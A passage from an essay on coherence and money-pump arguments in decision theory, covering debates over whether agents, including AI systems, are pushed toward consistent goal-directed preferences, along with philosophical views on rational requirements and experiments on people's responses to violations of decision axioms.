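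A coherence argument therefore needs a premise about what the agent values. The accountant's own reasons supply one, as the car buyer's did. None of her reasons favours cycling through the same options, so Shah's construction doesn't excuse her.

Wentworth gives a similar answer in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*. He argues that the theorems have content when people measure an agent's waste in resources they care about, such as money or energy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) applies results of this kind, including Afriat's theorem, to language models. According to that theorem, a shopper's purchases at known prices fit a utility function on which more is better exactly when they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference. They violate it exactly when they contain a cycle of the kind that Echenique and colleagues' index measures, as in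 the example with tea and cake, so the theorem does exclude some behaviour.

Andrews proposes using such conditions to test and train models, because a tester needs only the model's own choices, not correct answers. Passing shows that some objective fits the choices, but Andrews stresses that the objective could be terrible. The tests also have to be hard enough. In one study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means full consistency, but each problem involved only two goods and the number of budgets was fairly small. Another, by Tak and colleagues (2026), found that language models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but that models that used more reasoning satisfied them substantially better.

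Some of Shah's critics accept his construction but still expect capable agents to become more coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nevertheless argues that coherence arguments show there is pressure on agents to pursue goals, though no guarantee that they will.

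Yudkowsky has since argued that the pressure toward coherence comes from training. Developers reward AI systems for results, and a system that runs in circles gets worse results, so training should remove the strange preferences that Shah's construction requires. His critics answer that this is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. One critic imagines a pretend stock market in a school where the pupils don't care how much play money they finish with, but want share prices to show funny numbers such as 666, and so leave easy profits uncollected. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving traders with consistent aims to dominate the market.

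This kind of pressure would work against the accountant's cycle, which costs her money she wants. It has little effect on a gap in preferences if the agent follows Petersen's rule, because that agent wastes nothing.

### A warning or a symptom

A money pump can serve as a practical warning that certain preferences will cost the agent money. The warning is only as serious as the risk of being offered the right series of trades, and few people meet a recruiter who knows their preferences and keeps coming back. But people can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit them. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis.

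On another reading, the loss is a symptom of a fault that exists even if nobody ever offers a trade. Ramsey remarked in 1926 that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented. Brian Skyrms developed this idea in the 1980s, arguing that the real fault is valuing the same arrangement differently under two descriptions, and that the bookmaker's bets only illustrate it. The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1996 that if degrees of belief would justify a set of bets that is certain to lose, they are defective even if the believer never bets.

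Gustafsson's view in *Money-Pump Arguments* is close to this. When the accountant pays £100 to keep a job she already has, Gustafsson grants that her choice seems rational given her preferences. His argument targets the structure of those preferences, which stops her from keeping the job for free.

The accountant's cyclic preferences fit both readings. They can cost her money, and they also make her value the same offers differently depending on the order in which she considers them, since she takes whichever of the three she considers last. Nothing about the salary, commute or work could justify that difference.

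The woman whose preferences have a gap doesn't give any option two different values, because she declines to measure law and the clarinet on one scale. If she trades a legal job for the clarinet, and then the clarinet for a worse legal job, she has used her freedom to choose carelessly, but she hasn't valued either job inconsistently. The money pump is therefore only a practical warning for her, and she can avoid it by remembering what she has turned down.

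When preferences depend on context, the two readings often lead to different conclusions. The bean shopper values the same can differently depending on whether a small can that she won't buy is next to it. That is a symptom of a fault, even though she can easily avoid losing money. The tenant values the river flat differently after hearing about the heating because she has learned something, which is no fault, but her broker can still take her money. Christensen observed in 1991 that a bookmaker can profit from a husband and wife who disagree, without either of them being irrational. One person's earlier and later views may likewise differ without any irrationality.

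The consultant who dropped the product launch shows the symptom only if she thinks the three accusations cancel out and leave the evidence unchanged. If she does, she has put two different values on the same launch.

### Whether coherence has authority of its own

Even if a cycle is a symptom of a fault, philosophers disagree about what the fault is. Broome holds that rationality imposes requirements on combinations of attitudes. One such requirement forbids the accountant to hold all three of her preferences together, but doesn't determine which she should give up. Broome believes people have a reason to meet such requirements, but admits he can't prove it.

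Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that we have no reason to be coherent as such. Suppose someone believes that he ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. His health gives him a reason to go, and coherence gives him no additional reason. In later work, Kolodny denied that there are any requirements of coherence at all. If someone holds two contradictory beliefs, the evidence fails to support at least one of them, so he has already made a mistake in responding to the evidence. Raz similarly held that incoherence shows that a person's ability to respond to reasons has failed somewhere, but isn't a further failure.

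All three can criticize the accountant. If "better than" can't be circular, at least one of her preferences is mistaken, and she has a reason to correct it even without a separate duty of coherence. Kolodny and Raz can also suggest where the mistake might lie, since counting treats a £20,000 difference in salary as no more important than a small one.

The disagreement matters more when reasons leave a choice open. Suppose the woman comes to prefer ordinary law to the clarinet, and the clarinet to better-paid law. Her reasons don't settle either comparison, so each preference on its own may be permissible. But she also prefers better-paid law to ordinary law, which completes a cycle. Broome can object to the combination, but someone who recognizes only reasons has to respond to the cycle in some other way.

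One possible answer is that she shouldn't strictly prefer an option that her reasons don't favour, so she would have to return to being undecided. Another is that reasons apply to whole plans as well as to single choices, and she has a reason to reject any plan that swaps better-paid law for ordinary law. This second answer covers every case in which she foresees such trades. If she never faces them, however, it gives no grounds for objecting to her cycle, whereas Broome still objects to it.

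### Incoherence as one more argument

An agent can also take a middle position and treat incoherence as one more argument to weigh along with the others. This suits an agent that already decides by arguments. Kolodny and Raz could also accept it if the argument is that a cycle is evidence of a mistake.

Suppose a committee compares three job applicants in pairs and thinks each of its three verdicts has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. It then notices that the verdicts form a cycle. If the true ranking has no cycles, the verdicts can't all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that any particular one is right falls to about 63%. If the committee had instead been 99% sure of two verdicts and 70% sure of the third, the chance that the third is right would fall to about 4%, while the chance for each of the others would stay near 97%, so the committee would have a strong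 reason to reverse the third.

The accountant can't apply this calculation directly, because her three verdicts all come from the same rule of counting majorities. The cycle is therefore evidence against the rule. She can still reply that she is more confident in the rule than in transitivity. The middle position requires her only to take the argument seriously, but Broome would say that she is still irrational if she considers the argument and rejects it.

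This argument is much weaker when preferences are incomplete. Transitivity restricts which preferences an agent can hold together, while completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of options. Two contradictory verdicts are evidence of a mistake, but an agent may be right to reach no verdict when its reasons don't settle the matter.

### How people respond to a conflict with an axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage faced such a conflict himself when Allais gave him a problem like the one with the switch. Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violated his own theory. In a book of 1954 he described how he then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

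| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If the draw produces one of tickets 12 to 100, Savage gets the same prize from gamble 1 as from gamble 2, and the same prize from gamble 3 as from gamble 4. On the other 11 tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage decided that he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4 after all, and felt that he had corrected an error.

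The table didn't force that particular change, because he could also have restored consistency by preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1. The table also leaves out why many people are drawn to gamble 1, which is that every ticket wins. That reason concerns the whole row, so anyone who compares the gambles one column at a time will miss it. Allais knew the argument for the axiom and still rejected it.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They had students choose in problems of this kind, gave them a written argument for the opposite choice, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom did so again, so their violations were unlikely to be slips that a clear explanation would correct.

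Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported a more favourable result for the axioms in 2022. They first asked participants, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, including transitivity and independence. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had selected. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

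The two experiments differ in what participants had heard and done before they reconsidered. Slovic and Tversky gave participants written arguments for and against the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed a rule, which may have made them reluctant to abandon it. A rule can also sound more attractive on its own than it does next to an objection. People's acceptance of an axiom may therefore depend on which arguments they have heard, as the tenant's choice of flat did.
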